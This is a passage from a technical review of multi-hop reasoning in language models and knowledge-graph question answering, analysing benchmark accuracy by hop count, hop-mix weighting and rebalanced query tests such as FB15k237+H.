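These results concern facts in the prompt. For memorized facts, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can answer a k-hop question in one pass. It can use k layers, each wide enough to look up any memorized fact, or it can store every answer within k hops in its internal representation of the starting entity. With 10 relations, the second method requires storing 10 one-hop answers, 100 two-hop answers and 1,000 three-hop answers for each entity. The paper also proves that a model needs either the extra layers or the extra storage. The proof assumes random facts, which are the hardest to compress, whereas real facts have patterns that could reduce the storage needed.

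Learning to combine memorized facts may take a lot of training data. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on invented facts about 500 entities with 20 relations, and the models had to answer without writing any steps. For two-hop questions, 20,000 training examples were enough, but three-hop questions took 200,000 and four-hop questions took two million. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 four-hop examples were enough. They conclude that the number of relation combinations, 20^k for k hops, matters more than the number of facts to join. Teaching the models shorter questions first cut the four-hop requirement to 100,000 examples.

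They also proved that if the attention pattern doesn't depend on the starting entity, some sets of relations require at least k/(8qdH) layers, where d is the total width of a layer. For their GPT-2 model at 16-bit precision, this bound requires a second layer only beyond about 1.2 million hops.

### Why written steps help

A model can avoid the limits on a single pass by writing intermediate steps, known as chain of thought. If it first writes that John's mother is Helen, Helen's name becomes part of the text, and the next pass has only one hop left. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that one layer is enough for any number of hops when the model writes these steps. Each entity's representation has to hold only its direct facts, because the model can look up Helen's facts after writing her name. Chen and colleagues showed that one layer with L written steps can solve the task that L layers cannot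 solve without them.

Questions with more hops require more written steps. For the letter task, Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer model needs at least k written tokens for k hops unless the model is very large. Each written step can also be wrong, so errors can still compound.

### What the theorems leave open at two or three hops

None of these theorems shows that a modern model must fail at two or three hops. *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (2026) notes that its lower bound on layers holds only when the number of hops grows with the input, so the bound doesn't apply to its own experiments, which use one to three hops. The theorems also concern whether a model can answer every possible question of a given kind, not how accurate it is on average on typical ones.

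*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) uses the theorem by Peng and colleagues to motivate a study of how accuracy varies with hop count in questions about patient records. If accuracy fell as hops increased, that would be weak evidence for a limit on computation, because compounding errors would also lower accuracy.

A model with enough layers to combine two facts may not learn to do so in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model that knew both facts but couldn't combine them if the second had never served as a second hop in training. Ravfogel and colleagues showed by construction that two sufficiently wide layers can combine two facts, so the failure probably comes from what the model learned.

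### Telling the explanations apart

A decline with hops fits all three explanations, but they differ on what should happen when researchers change the test:

| Change | Compounding error | Search | Limit on one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a condition without adding depth | Accuracy falls about as much as with another hop | Accuracy may rise, because the condition rules out candidates | Little change, because the model can check conditions in parallel |
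| Put exactly the needed triples in the prompt | A smaller decline with hops, caused by failed joins | No decline with hops | The decline can remain |
| Let the model write intermediate steps | The decline remains unless the model catches its mistakes | Little change | The decline mostly disappears |

Cattaneo and colleagues found that systems did badly on questions with three or more seed entities, even at one hop. This fits compounding error better than a limit on what a model can do in one pass.

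## Accuracy by hop count on the standard benchmarks

Most published evidence about hops comes from sorting a test set's questions by hop count and scoring each group. On MetaQA, three-hop questions were once much harder than one-hop questions, but the difference has almost disappeared. On CWQ, questions with three or more hops still get the lowest scores, but several systems do better at two hops than at one.

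These comparisons are observational. Questions with different hop counts also differ in their relations, wording and number of correct answers, because nobody lengthens a one-hop question while keeping everything else the same. Any of these differences can change a score as much as an extra hop does.

### The MetaQA record

| System | Year | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV-Mem | 2016 | 96.2 | 82.7 | 48.9 |
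| GRAFT-Net | 2018 | 97.0 | 94.8 | 77.7 |
| PullNet | 2019 | 97.0 | 99.9 | 91.4 |
| EmbedKGQA | 2020 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 94.8 |
| NSM | 2021 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| M-ER | 2026 | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.3 |

The figures are Hits@1 in percent. The last row comes from *Efficient LLM-based Subgraph Retrieval for Multi-Hop Knowledge Base Question Answering* by Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who built M-ER. In *Meet, Compare, or Abstain*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked the older scores against the original papers.

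KV-Mem stores facts as key-value pairs and learns to match a question to the right keys. It lost 13.5 points at the second hop and another 33.8 at the third. Independent errors can't explain this pattern, because if KV-Mem got each hop right 96.2% of the time, it would still score 89.0% at three hops. GRAFT-Net, which collects a small part of the graph around the question and scores the nodes in it as possible answers, also lost far more at the third hop than at the second. The search explanation fits these results better.

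Among later systems, EmbedKGQA scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer (Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues, 2026, *Theseus in the Graph*), so it can't exclude the answer by first selecting the wrong neighbourhood. NSM gets training signals for the intermediate steps from a second network, which reasons in both directions. In M-ER, a language model proposes the next node, the system matches the proposal to nodes in the graph, and the model scores the partial path. A search program then uses the scores to choose which path to extend.

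Better search therefore probably closed the gap, although these systems differ in too many ways to be sure from the table. A large language model was neither necessary nor sufficient for high accuracy at three hops. NSM reached 98.9% without one, while StructGPT, a 2023 system built on one, scored only 79.6% when Yuan and colleagues reran it.

### Nine relations and a few dozen question types

Shrestha and Kim made a cleaner comparison by changing only the planning model's training and keeping the graph, search program and test questions the same. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that planned badly, on relation plans that GPT-5-mini had written for 10,000 questions at each hop count.

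| Planner | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 87.4 | 75.2 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 99.9 | 99.4 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.0 |

These are Hit scores. The small model did poorly at three hops mostly because it could not write the kind of plan that MetaQA requires, and examples fixed that problem.

MetaQA makes such plans easy to learn. Its training set has 114,196 three-hop questions of only 15 types, or about 7,600 examples of each. A system can do well by recognising the type, because the type determines which relations to follow. MetaQA has nine relations, compared with 7,058 in the Freebase data that *Reward on Path* uses for WebQSP and CWQ. Shrestha and Kim also state the number of hops in the prompt, unlike people typing a search query, so their planners never have to work out how long the path should be.

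M-ER's results on the other test sets show how much the graph matters. It scored 99.3% on MetaQA's three-hop questions about films but only 78.9% on WebQSP, where no question needs more than two hops. A one-hop question on WebQSP can involve a harder search than a three-hop question on MetaQA. For example, "What language did Jewish people speak?" needs a single hop, but the seed entity has 5,308 links in Freebase, of which 5,149 lead to individual people and only 25 lead to languages.

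A high score on MetaQA also doesn't prove that a system made the intended hops. Hernandez and colleagues point out that the dataset doesn't include evidence paths for its questions, so researchers can't directly compare the path a system took with the intended one.

### Why two hops can score above one on MetaQA

Every system in the first table from PullNet onwards scores higher on two-hop questions than on one-hop questions. Adding a hop doesn't make a question easier, so the higher scores must come from other differences in the questions or from the scoring.

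The one-hop questions, taken from WikiMovies, ask about different things from the two-hop ones. Some ask which films a word or name describes, and the answer depends on tags attached to the films, which none of the two-hop types use. A person's name can be a tag, so "What films can be described by Steven Spielberg?" is easy to mistake for a question about the films he directed.

Shrestha and Kim's results for four planners fit this explanation. About one in six of the answers each planner returned for one-hop questions were wrong, compared with 2% to 11% for two-hop questions. The one-hop share is nearly the same for weak and strong planners, which suggests that the errors come from the questions rather than the models. Scoring the tag questions separately would show whether this is right.

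Hits@1 may also favour two-hop questions because they tend to have more correct answers. If ten actors are correct answers to a question, ranking any one of them first counts as a hit.

### When the language model only parses the question

LatWeave, built by Ren and colleagues, uses a language model even less than M-ER does. For MetaQA, it calls the model once per question to translate the question into a list of constraints, guided by nine worked examples. An ordinary program then applies the constraints to the graph and returns everything that satisfies them.

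| Measure | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| All correct answers, extras allowed | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| F1 | 98.0 | 94.5 | 93.7 |
| Exactly the reference answers | 94.5 | 62.4 | 53.0 |

The number of hops makes almost no difference by the first two measures. Ren and colleagues conclude that depth does not make questions harder for their method. This is true but unsurprising, because an ordinary program joins the triples and the language model only has to understand the question, which MetaQA's templates make easy.

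The exact score in the last row falls by more than 40 points. LatWeave nearly always finds all the correct answers, but it often adds a wrong one. Ren and colleagues attribute the misses to one or two extra or wrong entities, and the fall to the strictness of the measure. Longer answer lists leave more room for error, and the exact score is 83.3% for questions with one answer but 37.9% for those with eleven or more. Still, nearly half of the three-hop results are scored as incomplete or partly wrong, though some of these may be correct because many of MetaQA's reference lists contain errors.

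The flat scores also depend on a complete graph. Ren and colleagues used a language model to extract facts from the text in MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, and then tried the same approach. LatWeave got 4.8% of the two-hop questions exactly right and none of the three- or four-hop ones. Nearly half the chains failed at the first hop.

### WebQSP and CWQ

*Reward on Path* sorts WebQSP and CWQ questions by hop count, leaving out those whose answers are missing from its graph data. Its system, RoP, trains a language model to write sequences of relations, follows them through the graph, and gives the results to GPT-4o. In GCR, an earlier system, a language model can write only paths that exist in the graph, and GPT-4o then answers from those paths.

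| Test set and hops | RoP Hit | GCR Hit | RoP F1 | GCR F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP, 1 | 92.4 | 90.1 | 84.5 | 71.7 |
| WebQSP, 2 | 92.3 | 88.5 | 80.7 | 69.7 |
| CWQ, 1 | 75.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 | 60.6 |
| CWQ, 2 | 83.8 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 65.6 |
| CWQ, 3 or more | 64.7 | 51.5 | 56.2 | 47.7 |

On WebQSP, accuracy is only slightly lower on two-hop questions than on one-hop questions. On CWQ, both systems do best on two-hop questions, by both measures, and worst on questions with three or more hops.

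Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, also report scores by hop and leave out questions in the same way. Their system, RAPL, uses a small neural network to select paths for a language model to read. They compare it with *Reasoning on Graphs* and with SubgraphRAG, which scores triples one at a time and passes on the best 100. These are the Hit scores on CWQ:

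| System | Answering model | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning on Graphs* | Llama 2 7B | 66.3 | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| SubgraphRAG | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 | 68.9 | 47.4 |
| SubgraphRAG | GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| RAPL, about 29 triples | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 62.8 | 55.6 |
| RAPL, about 29 triples | GPT-4o-mini | 69.7 | 70.8 | 57.9 |
| RAPL, about 52 triples | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 71.5 | 63.2 |
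| RAPL, about 52 triples | GPT-4o-mini | 72.2 | 71.6 | 64.7 |

In both papers, questions with three or more hops get the lowest Hit scores. These questions make up only 6.1% of this subset, or at most about 215 questions, so each score for them has a margin of error of at least six points either way. For most of the systems, the drop is larger than this margin.

The table also gives some evidence that finding the facts and using them both get harder on deep questions. Giving GPT-4o-mini about 52 of RAPL's triples instead of 29 raised Hit by 6.8 points at three or more hops, but by only 2.5 at one hop and 0.8 at two. Some of the deep questions had evidently failed because the prompt lacked a needed triple. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, the extra triples helped all three groups about equally. Replacing Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o-mini as SubgraphRAG's answering model also helped the deepest group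 most, by 7.0 points compared with about four for the others.

### Why two hops can score above one on CWQ

The papers' results agree less on how scores for one-hop and two-hop questions compare. RoP scores 8.3 points higher on two-hop questions than on one-hop questions, GCR 7.2 and SubgraphRAG over five, while RAPL scores nearly the same on both. RoP's difference is too large to be chance in a test set of this size.

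Hop labels may be part of the reason. They probably give the shortest distance from a seed entity to the answer. If so, one-hop questions in CWQ are rarely simple. Every CWQ question extends a simpler one, so a question labeled one-hop usually contains another condition or a comparison, or the graph has a shorter path to the answer than the one the question describes.

Some two-hop questions, meanwhile, are simpler than their label suggests. Yao, Li and colleagues give the example "What movie with film character named Woodson did Tupac star in?" Freebase connects Tupac to the film *Gridlock'd* through an unnamed node for the role:

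Tupac → film role → unnamed node → film → *Gridlock'd*

The path has two triples, but most people would see one fact, that Tupac was in the film, plus a condition on the character's name.

The hop labels are also uncertain. *Reasoning on Graphs* lists 41% of CWQ questions as one-hop, while Yao, Li and colleagues list 28% of their subset, which leaves out questions with missing answers. Leaving those out should raise the one-hop share if anything, because nearby answers are the least likely to be missing. The two papers therefore probably counted hops differently.

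Training could also affect accuracy. Two-hop questions make up 65.9% of the CWQ subset, and if the training questions have a similar mix, the systems trained on more two-hop questions than any other kind. Systems that learn from shortest paths may also learn the wrong path for one-hop questions with a shortcut. RAPL partly avoids this by asking GPT-4o to pick training paths that match the question, including paths up to two hops longer than the shortest.

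The comparison between RAPL and SubgraphRAG comes closest to a test, because both passed their triples to GPT-4o-mini. With its larger selection of triples, RAPL scored 4.9 points higher than SubgraphRAG on one-hop questions and 1.1 points lower on two-hop questions. The two-hop advantage therefore depends at least partly on how a system selects its facts. But bad training paths can't fully explain it, because RoP is also trained to favor some answer-reaching paths over others, and it has the largest two-hop advantage.

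Lenient scoring doesn't explain the pattern either, since F1 rises along with Hit for both RoP and GCR. Faulty reference answers could contribute if they are more common in one group than another. Neither paper's analysis by hop separates the effects of extra conditions, unnamed nodes and training practice. Researchers could do so by regrouping the same questions by how many seed entities they have and how many named facts they need.

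### Why scores from different papers don't line up

Wang and Yu (2026) argue in *KG-Reasoner* that a competing system, KG-Agent, makes the task artificially easy. KG-Agent cuts Freebase down to a small piece for each question, which removes most of the wrong paths in advance. Wang and Yu's model queries Freebase as it reasons.

*Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Man and Nguyen, 2026) tested one system on two knowledge graphs. With prepared pieces of Freebase, the system scored 85.5% on WebQSP and 74.9% on CWQ. With all of Wikidata, it scored 78.6% and 73.4%. Accuracy fell by 6.9 points on WebQSP, the simpler test set, and by 1.5 points on CWQ. Man and Nguyen suggest that the prepared pieces often expose the answer path directly when a question is short. If so, testing on prepared pieces makes short questions look easier than they are and exaggerates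 how much extra hops reduce accuracy. The experiment also changed the relation names and the accepted spellings of answers, so the size of the graph may not account for the whole difference.

Leaving out questions can change a score even more. RoP's Hit on CWQ is 71.1% for the full test set and 80.3% for the subset in the table of results by hop count. Deep questions are the most likely to lose their answers when researchers trim the graph, so the deep questions that remain may be easier than average.

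Papers also mix up Hit and Hits@1. Man and Nguyen list GNN-RAG, a system that selects facts with a neural network, at 66.8% on CWQ as Hits@1, while Yao, Li and colleagues list the same figure as Hit. *Reward on Path* tested GNN-RAG and reports a Hit of 65.3% and a Hits@1 of 60.5%.

Think-on-Graph, the system that searches hop by hop, shows how far these differences can add up. All the scores below appear in the papers as Hits@1:

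| Source of the score | Language model | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, as quoted by Wang and Yu | GPT-4 | 82.6 | 67.6 |
| Wang and Yu, a pipeline based on it | Qwen3-30B | 82.1 | 67.7 |
| Wang and Yu, the same pipeline | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2 | 58.9 |
| *Reward on Path* | GPT-4o | 72.1 | 51.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2 | 49.8 |

Replacing Qwen3-30B with Llama 3.1 8B lowered the same pipeline's CWQ score by nearly nine points. But GPT-4o scored almost 16 points lower than the older GPT-4, probably because the two teams used different graph data, settings or scoring. That gap is almost twice RoP's gain from one hop to two, so comparing one paper's one-hop score with another's three-hop score would give very weak evidence of how hop count affects accuracy.

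The CWQ scores by hop also come from older models, dating from 2023 and 2024, so current models may have a different pattern across hops. In El Khatib and Difallah's test, GPT-5.5 scored higher on CWQ from memory than RoP did on the full test set with GPT-4o and a graph.

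## How an uneven mix of questions distorts accuracy on deep questions

A system's overall accuracy is an average over all the questions in a test set, so it depends mostly on whichever hop counts are common. Write w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the shares of questions with one, two, and three or more hops, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the scores on those groups. Then:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

The three shares make up the hop mix. If few questions are deep, even a large change in s₃ barely moves the overall score. If the mix changes, the overall score can change even when s₁, s₂ and s₃ stay the same.

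### Working out the mix behind the CWQ scores

*Reward on Path* gives Hit scores on its CWQ subset both by hop count and overall. The overall scores are 80.3% for RoP and 71.1% for GCR. Together with the scores by hop count, they give three equations for the three shares:

75.5w₁ + 83.8w₂ + 64.7w₃ = 80.3

67.3w₁ + 74.5w₂ + 51.5w₃ = 71.1

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

*Simple Is Effective* (2024), which introduced both SubgraphRAG and this subset, lists the questions as 28.0% one-hop, 65.9% two-hop and 6.1% deeper. Those shares reproduce the overall Hit and F1 scores of both RoP and GCR to within a tenth of a point. Calculating the shares from published scores gives about 29%, 65% and 6%, but rounding makes the result imprecise. Using RoP's Hit and F1 scores instead gives 36%, 61% and 3%.

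*Reward on Path* (RoP) highlights a 12.7-point gain over SubgraphRAG on questions with three or more hops. Only 6% of the questions are in that group, so the gain adds 0.7 or 0.8 points to the overall score, as much as an extra 1.2 points on two-hop questions would. RoP's overall Hit on the full CWQ test set had a standard deviation of 0.4 points across three runs, so anyone who saw only the overall scores could mistake the gain for noise. RoP would still have scored 76.4% if it had failed every deep question. WebQSP has no questions beyond two hops, so being unable to make a third hop doesn't lower a system's score there.

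The 12.7-point figure may also be too high. Leaving out questions with missing answers should raise scores, and it does for RoP and GCR, but SubgraphRAG's Hit falls from 67.3% on the full test set to 64.7% on the subset. The two scores probably come from different setups, perhaps with different answering models.

### Two systems that only look equal

*Simple Is Effective* also measured how many of the correct answers appear among the triples that each system retrieves from the graph. On CWQ, two systems tie exactly:

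| System | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 or more | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning on Graphs* | 92.0 | 82.7 | 62.8 | 84.1 |
| GNN-RAG | 85.3 | 84.1 | 78.7 | 84.1 |

GNN-RAG finds more of the answers to deep questions, leading by almost 16 points. It ties overall because it trails by 6.7 points on 28% of the questions, which cancels out leads elsewhere that are either smaller or on fewer questions. If 41% of the questions had one hop and 21% had three or more, GNN-RAG would lead by 1.1 points overall.

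### Papers disagree about the mix

That second mix is the one that *Reasoning on Graphs* gives for CWQ itself. Other papers give different ones:

| Source | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning on Graphs* | 40.9% | 38.3% | 20.8% |
| *KG-TRACES*, test questions | 22.1% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| *Simple Is Effective* | 28.0% | 65.9% | 6.1% |
| *Decoding on Graphs*, 2,617 questions | 71.4% | 28.6% with two or more | |

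*Decoding on Graphs* (2024) counts hops by the shortest path. *Simple Is Effective* trains its system on shortest paths, so its hop counts are probably shortest-path lengths too. Even then, trimming the graph or choosing a different seed entity can change the counts.

*KG-TRACES* (2025) reports nearly the same mix for training and test questions, with 24.7% of training questions at one hop, so the choice between the two sets doesn't explain the disagreement. Leaving out questions with missing answers probably lowers the share of deep questions in the subset, but it can't explain why *Reasoning on Graphs* reports almost twice the share of one-hop questions that *KG-TRACES* does.

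The first three papers in the table nearly agree on WebQSP, with between 64% and 66% of questions at one hop. Annotators chose one seed entity for each WebQSP question, whereas many CWQ questions have several, so the papers may differ on CWQ mainly because they count from different seed entities. *Decoding on Graphs* is again the exception, with only 2% of WebQSP questions above one hop, possibly because it treats the two triples around an unnamed Freebase node as a single link.

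Later papers can also misstate these figures when repeating them. *Enrich-on-Graph* (2025) gives the same mix as *Reasoning on Graphs*, but states that questions with "more than 2 hops" make up 59.09% of CWQ. That is the share with two or more hops, and the share with more than two is 20.75%, according to the paper's own table.

### What reweighting can and can't fix

Applying the different mixes to RoP's scores by hop count gives these overall Hit scores:

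| Mix | RoP's overall Hit |
|---|---|
| *Simple Is Effective* | 80.3 |
| *KG-TRACES* | 78.1 |
| *Reasoning on Graphs* | 76.4 |

Changing only the mix changes accuracy by 3.9 points. A system two points less accurate than RoP at every hop count would score 78.3% on the first mix, which is higher than RoP's score on the third, so it would appear to be the better system.

These aren't predictions of how RoP would do under another paper's counting rule. Counting hops differently moves questions from one group to another, which changes the scores by hop count but not the overall score. The overall score changes only if the questions change. So combining one paper's mix of questions with another paper's scores by hop count is valid only if both used the same rule.

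Giving each hop count equal weight makes deep questions matter more, and would put RoP's average at 74.7%. But it also gives a third of the weight to a group of about 200 questions, whose margin of error of at least six points would add about two points of uncertainty to the average. Reweighting also doesn't help if the deep questions come from a different source than the shallow ones, because hop count and source then change together. Publishing the score and number of questions for each group is safer than publishing any single average, because readers can then apply whatever mix suits their purpose.

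### Counting missing links instead of hops

Questions with the same hop count can differ in difficulty, depending on how many of the facts a system can look up and how many it has to infer. Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* that a query is hard when many of its facts are missing from the graph, and that the usual tests contain very few such queries.

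They study neural query-answering models, which are not language models. These models take a formal query instead of an English question. They learn numerical representations of the entities and relations from the links in the graph, then use them to rank every entity as a possible answer. They are designed to find answers that an ordinary database search misses because the graph is incomplete.

Researchers test these models by hiding some of the graph's links. FB15k237, one of the two most widely used test graphs, is a subset of Freebase with 14,505 entities and 310,079 links. The models learn from 272,115 of these, the training links. Researchers keep 20,438 (6.6%) for testing and use the rest for tuning.

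The queries come in standard types, where p stands for a path and i for an intersection of conditions:

| Type | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1p | One hop | Who directed *Jaws*? |
| 2p | Two hops | In what year was the director of *Jaws* born? |
| 3p | Three hops | Where is Ruprecht V of Nassau's mother-in-law buried? |
| 2i | Two conditions | Which films did Spielberg direct and Dreyfuss star in? |
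| 3i | Three conditions | Who was at the 2002 World Cup and played for Dinamo Zagreb and Sevilla? |
| 2i1p | Two conditions, then a hop | Which actor was in a film shot in New York City and released on Blu-ray? |
| 1p2i | Two hops, plus a condition | Which instrument is played by both Yehonatan Geffen's child and Francis Lickerish? |

Only the 2i1p example comes from Gregucci and colleagues. It has several correct answers in FB15k237, and some are much easier to find than others. One is Kirsten Dunst, reached through *Spider-Man 2*. Two of the three links that lead to her are training links, so a model has to predict only one. Another is Andy Serkis, reached through *King Kong*, but all three links that lead to him are missing.

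Gregucci and colleagues therefore sort query-answer pairs rather than whole queries. If several routes lead to the answer, they use the one with the fewest missing links. A pair needs partial inference if some links on that route are missing and the others are training links, and full inference if all of them are missing. The usual tests leave out pairs with no missing links, because a database search can answer those.

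Known links reduce a query to a simpler type. A three-hop query reduces to 1p if two of its links are known, since only one link remains to be predicted, and to 2p if one is known.

### Three-hop queries with only one link missing

Nearly all of the three-hop pairs in FB15k237 reduce to 1p. The table sets their shares beside the scores of QTO, one of the strongest models, which looks up the training links and predicts the others. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks multiplied by 100:

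| | One link missing | Two missing | All three missing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of three-hop pairs | 97.2% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 100% |
| QTO's MRR | 15.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 15.6 |

An MRR of 15.8 is what a model would get by always ranking the correct answer about sixth, while 5.0 corresponds to twentieth place. The overall score is almost identical to the score on the easiest pairs. If QTO doubled its score on pairs with all three links missing, from 5.0 to 10.0, the average would rise by about 0.005 points. Even a perfect score on them would add less than 0.1. (These figures are approximate, because MRR averages over the answers to each query before averaging over queries.)

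Most of this skew arises because the researchers hide few links. If each link had a 6.6% chance of being hidden, independently of the others, then among three-hop paths with at least one hidden link, 93% would have exactly one, 6.6% would have two, and 0.2% would have three. The real shares are even more uneven, probably because Gregucci and colleagues always choose the route with the fewest missing links. If the researchers hid half of the links instead, the shares would be 43%, 43% and 14%.

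An overall score can rise while a model gets worse at the hard pairs. Gregucci and colleagues slightly changed an older model, CQD, so that it always gives training links the highest possible score. On queries with two conditions, the overall MRR rose from 35.0 to 37.6, but it fell from 7.3 to 3.8 on the 4% of pairs where both links were missing.

### Known links still matter

Gregucci and colleagues conclude that the usual tests essentially measure how well a model predicts a single link. But their own results show that known links also affect the score. These are QTO's scores on FB15k237 when exactly one link is missing:

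| Query type | Known links | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| 1p | 0 | 46.7 |
| 2p | 1 | 16.7 |
| 3p | 2 | 15.8 |
| 2i | 1 | 40.8 |
| 3i | 2 | 56.4 |

These scores differ too much to depend only on the number of missing links. Adding one known hop to a path cuts the score by almost two thirds, but adding a second changes it little. The score is higher with two known conditions than with none.

This fits the search explanation, in which extra hops multiply the candidates and extra conditions rule some out. Gregucci and colleagues also found that CQD's scores fall as the number of known intermediate entities grows. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the query types involve different entities and relations. For example, the United States appears as a named entity in 30% of the 3i queries but under 1% of the 1p queries.

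The choice of pairs can also make an easy query type look hard. A query such as "Which film was released in Norway or had a make-up artist in its crew?" needs only one of its two links, so it should be about as easy as a one-hop query. But the usual test includes pairs in which one of the two links doesn't exist anywhere in the graph. Another model, GNN-QE, scored 16.2 with those pairs and 40.7 without them, which is close to its score of 42.8 on one-hop queries.

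### The rebalanced tests

Gregucci and colleagues built new versions of the tests with equal numbers of pairs at each level. For three-hop queries, they took 10,000 pairs for each number of missing links, from one to three. They also added queries with four hops and queries with four conditions, and limited how often any one entity or relation could appear.

Scores fell sharply. On queries with three conditions, QTO went from 54.6 on FB15k237 to 10.1 on the new version, FB15k237+H:

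| Test | One link missing | Two missing | All three missing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k237 | 56.4 | 15.4 | 5.4 | 54.6 |
| FB15k237+H | 40.0 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 10.1 |

The change in mix explains only part of this fall. The unweighted average of the three old scores is 25.7, so balancing the old pairs would have lowered QTO's score by about 29 points. The new test also contains different queries, and QTO does worse on them even when only one link is missing.

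The new overall score of 10.1 is also unbalanced, since the plain average of 40.0, 6.5 and 8.2 is 18.2. This is probably because the test has equal numbers of each kind of pair, but MRR gives equal weight to each query. Pairs with one missing link are common, so a few queries can supply all 10,000. The rarer pairs must come from many more queries, which then dominate the average. The new score therefore mostly reflects the harder pairs, whereas the old one mostly reflected the easiest.

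The mix also affects which model ranks highest. On queries with three conditions, QTO ranked first of seven models on the old test and CQD ranked sixth. On the new test, CQD ranked first and QTO ranked fourth.

### Do real graphs contain most of the links?

Equal shares may not be realistic. If a graph holds most of the facts its users ask about, most incomplete answers will lack just one link, so the old mix will be closer to what users experience. A model that does well on those answers is useful even if it fails when every link is missing.

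Gregucci and colleagues reply that the old mix isn't realistic either. Its share of hidden links comes from tests in which models predict one link at a time, and hiding links at random assumes that gaps in a graph are independent. Figures cited in *CQD-SHAP* (Abbasi and Heindorf, 2025) show how uneven the gaps can be. Of more than three million people in Freebase, only 25% have a recorded nationality and 6% have any information about their parents. In Wikidata, half of artists have a recorded place of birth.

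With gaps like these, a query about the nationality of someone's grandparents would rarely lack just one link. If the gaps were independent, all three links would be missing about two thirds of the time. But people with recorded parents are probably better documented in other ways, so the true share could be much lower. The realistic mix therefore depends on the graph and on what its users ask, and can't be inferred from a random split.

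One alternative to hiding links at random is to hide the newest ones. For ICEWS18+H, Gregucci and colleagues took a graph of political events, trained the models on the earliest 80% of the links, and tested them on the latest 10%. QTO scored 16.6 on one-hop queries, compared with 46.7 on FB15k237. Predicting later events is probably harder than predicting randomly hidden links, although the two graphs also differ in content.

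### Guessing without the named entity

Low scores on the rebalanced tests do not show how much the models infer, if at all. In *Counting Still Counts*, Brunink, Daza and colleagues (2025) compared five of these models with RELAX, a method that involves no training. RELAX replaces the named entities in a query with variables that can stand for any entity, then counts the paths that lead to each possible answer.

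Their example is "What is the location of the baseball team for which Aaron Judge plays?", with both links missing from the graph. RELAX drops Judge and looks up the locations of all baseball players' teams. In the example's made-up graph, five paths lead to the United States, five to Canada, three to Mexico, and one each to France and Spain. RELAX breaks the tie by counting everything located in each country, which puts the United States ahead of Canada, 100 to 80. If a tie remained, it would rank the entities by their total number of incoming links. The United States is the correct answer, but RELAX would give the same ranking for any other baseball player.

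These are the MRR scores on FB15k237+H:

| Query type | Five neural models | RELAX |
|---|---|---|
| One hop | 40.6 to 46.7 | 31.5 |
| Two hops | 4.4 to 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Three hops | 2.4 to 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Three conditions | 7.2 to 12.8 | 5.2 |

On three-hop queries, only one neural model beats RELAX, by 0.1 points. Brunink and colleagues suggest that the neural models do worse relative to RELAX on longer paths because their errors accumulate. That is plausible, but all the three-hop scores are so low that they leave little room for differences between models. On queries with three conditions, where the named entities narrow down the answer, all five neural models do better than RELAX.

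Brunink and colleagues found that RELAX and the neural models shared few top answers, and that combining the two consistently improved the results. So although their scores are equal, the neural models evidently pick up something that RELAX's simple path counting misses, and they also miss answers that it finds.

### What carries over to language models

The scores and percentages from these studies don't apply to language models, which take questions in English and have learned many facts that the graph lacks, but the way of counting does. For a language model, a fact is missing if it isn't in the prompt and the model hasn't learned it, so the number of missing facts depends on the model as well as the question. On the same three-hop question, one model may have to guess a single fact and another all three.

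Deleting triples from the graph could make accuracy fall with depth even if the model joined facts perfectly, because longer paths are more likely to lose at least one triple. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) tests systems built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, after randomly deleting 20% or 40% of the triples that WebQSP and CWQ questions need. If the deletions are independent, 20% deletion leaves 80% of one-triple paths intact but only 51% of three-triple paths. At 40%, the figures are 60% and 22%.

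Such tests also include too few of the hardest cases to measure accuracy on them. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* uses 300 questions at each level of deletion. About 18 to 62 of them have three or more hops, depending on which mix of hop counts is right for CWQ. Even at 40% deletion, only one to four questions would probably lose all three triples of a three-triple path.

A version of RELAX would also be useful for language models. Researchers could remove the name from a question, ask for the most likely answer, and count how often that answer is right. If a model can guess that a baseball player's team is in the United States without knowing who the player is, a correct answer to the full question is weak evidence that the model made either hop.

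## Experiments that supply the facts and vary the number of hops

A model can get a benchmark question wrong because it lacks a fact or because it fails to combine the facts it has. Some experiments rule out the first explanation by putting all the facts in the prompt or by checking beforehand that the model knows each one. Accuracy still falls steeply as the number of hops increases if the model has to answer immediately, but it usually falls much less if the model can write out its reasoning first.

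### The compositionality gap

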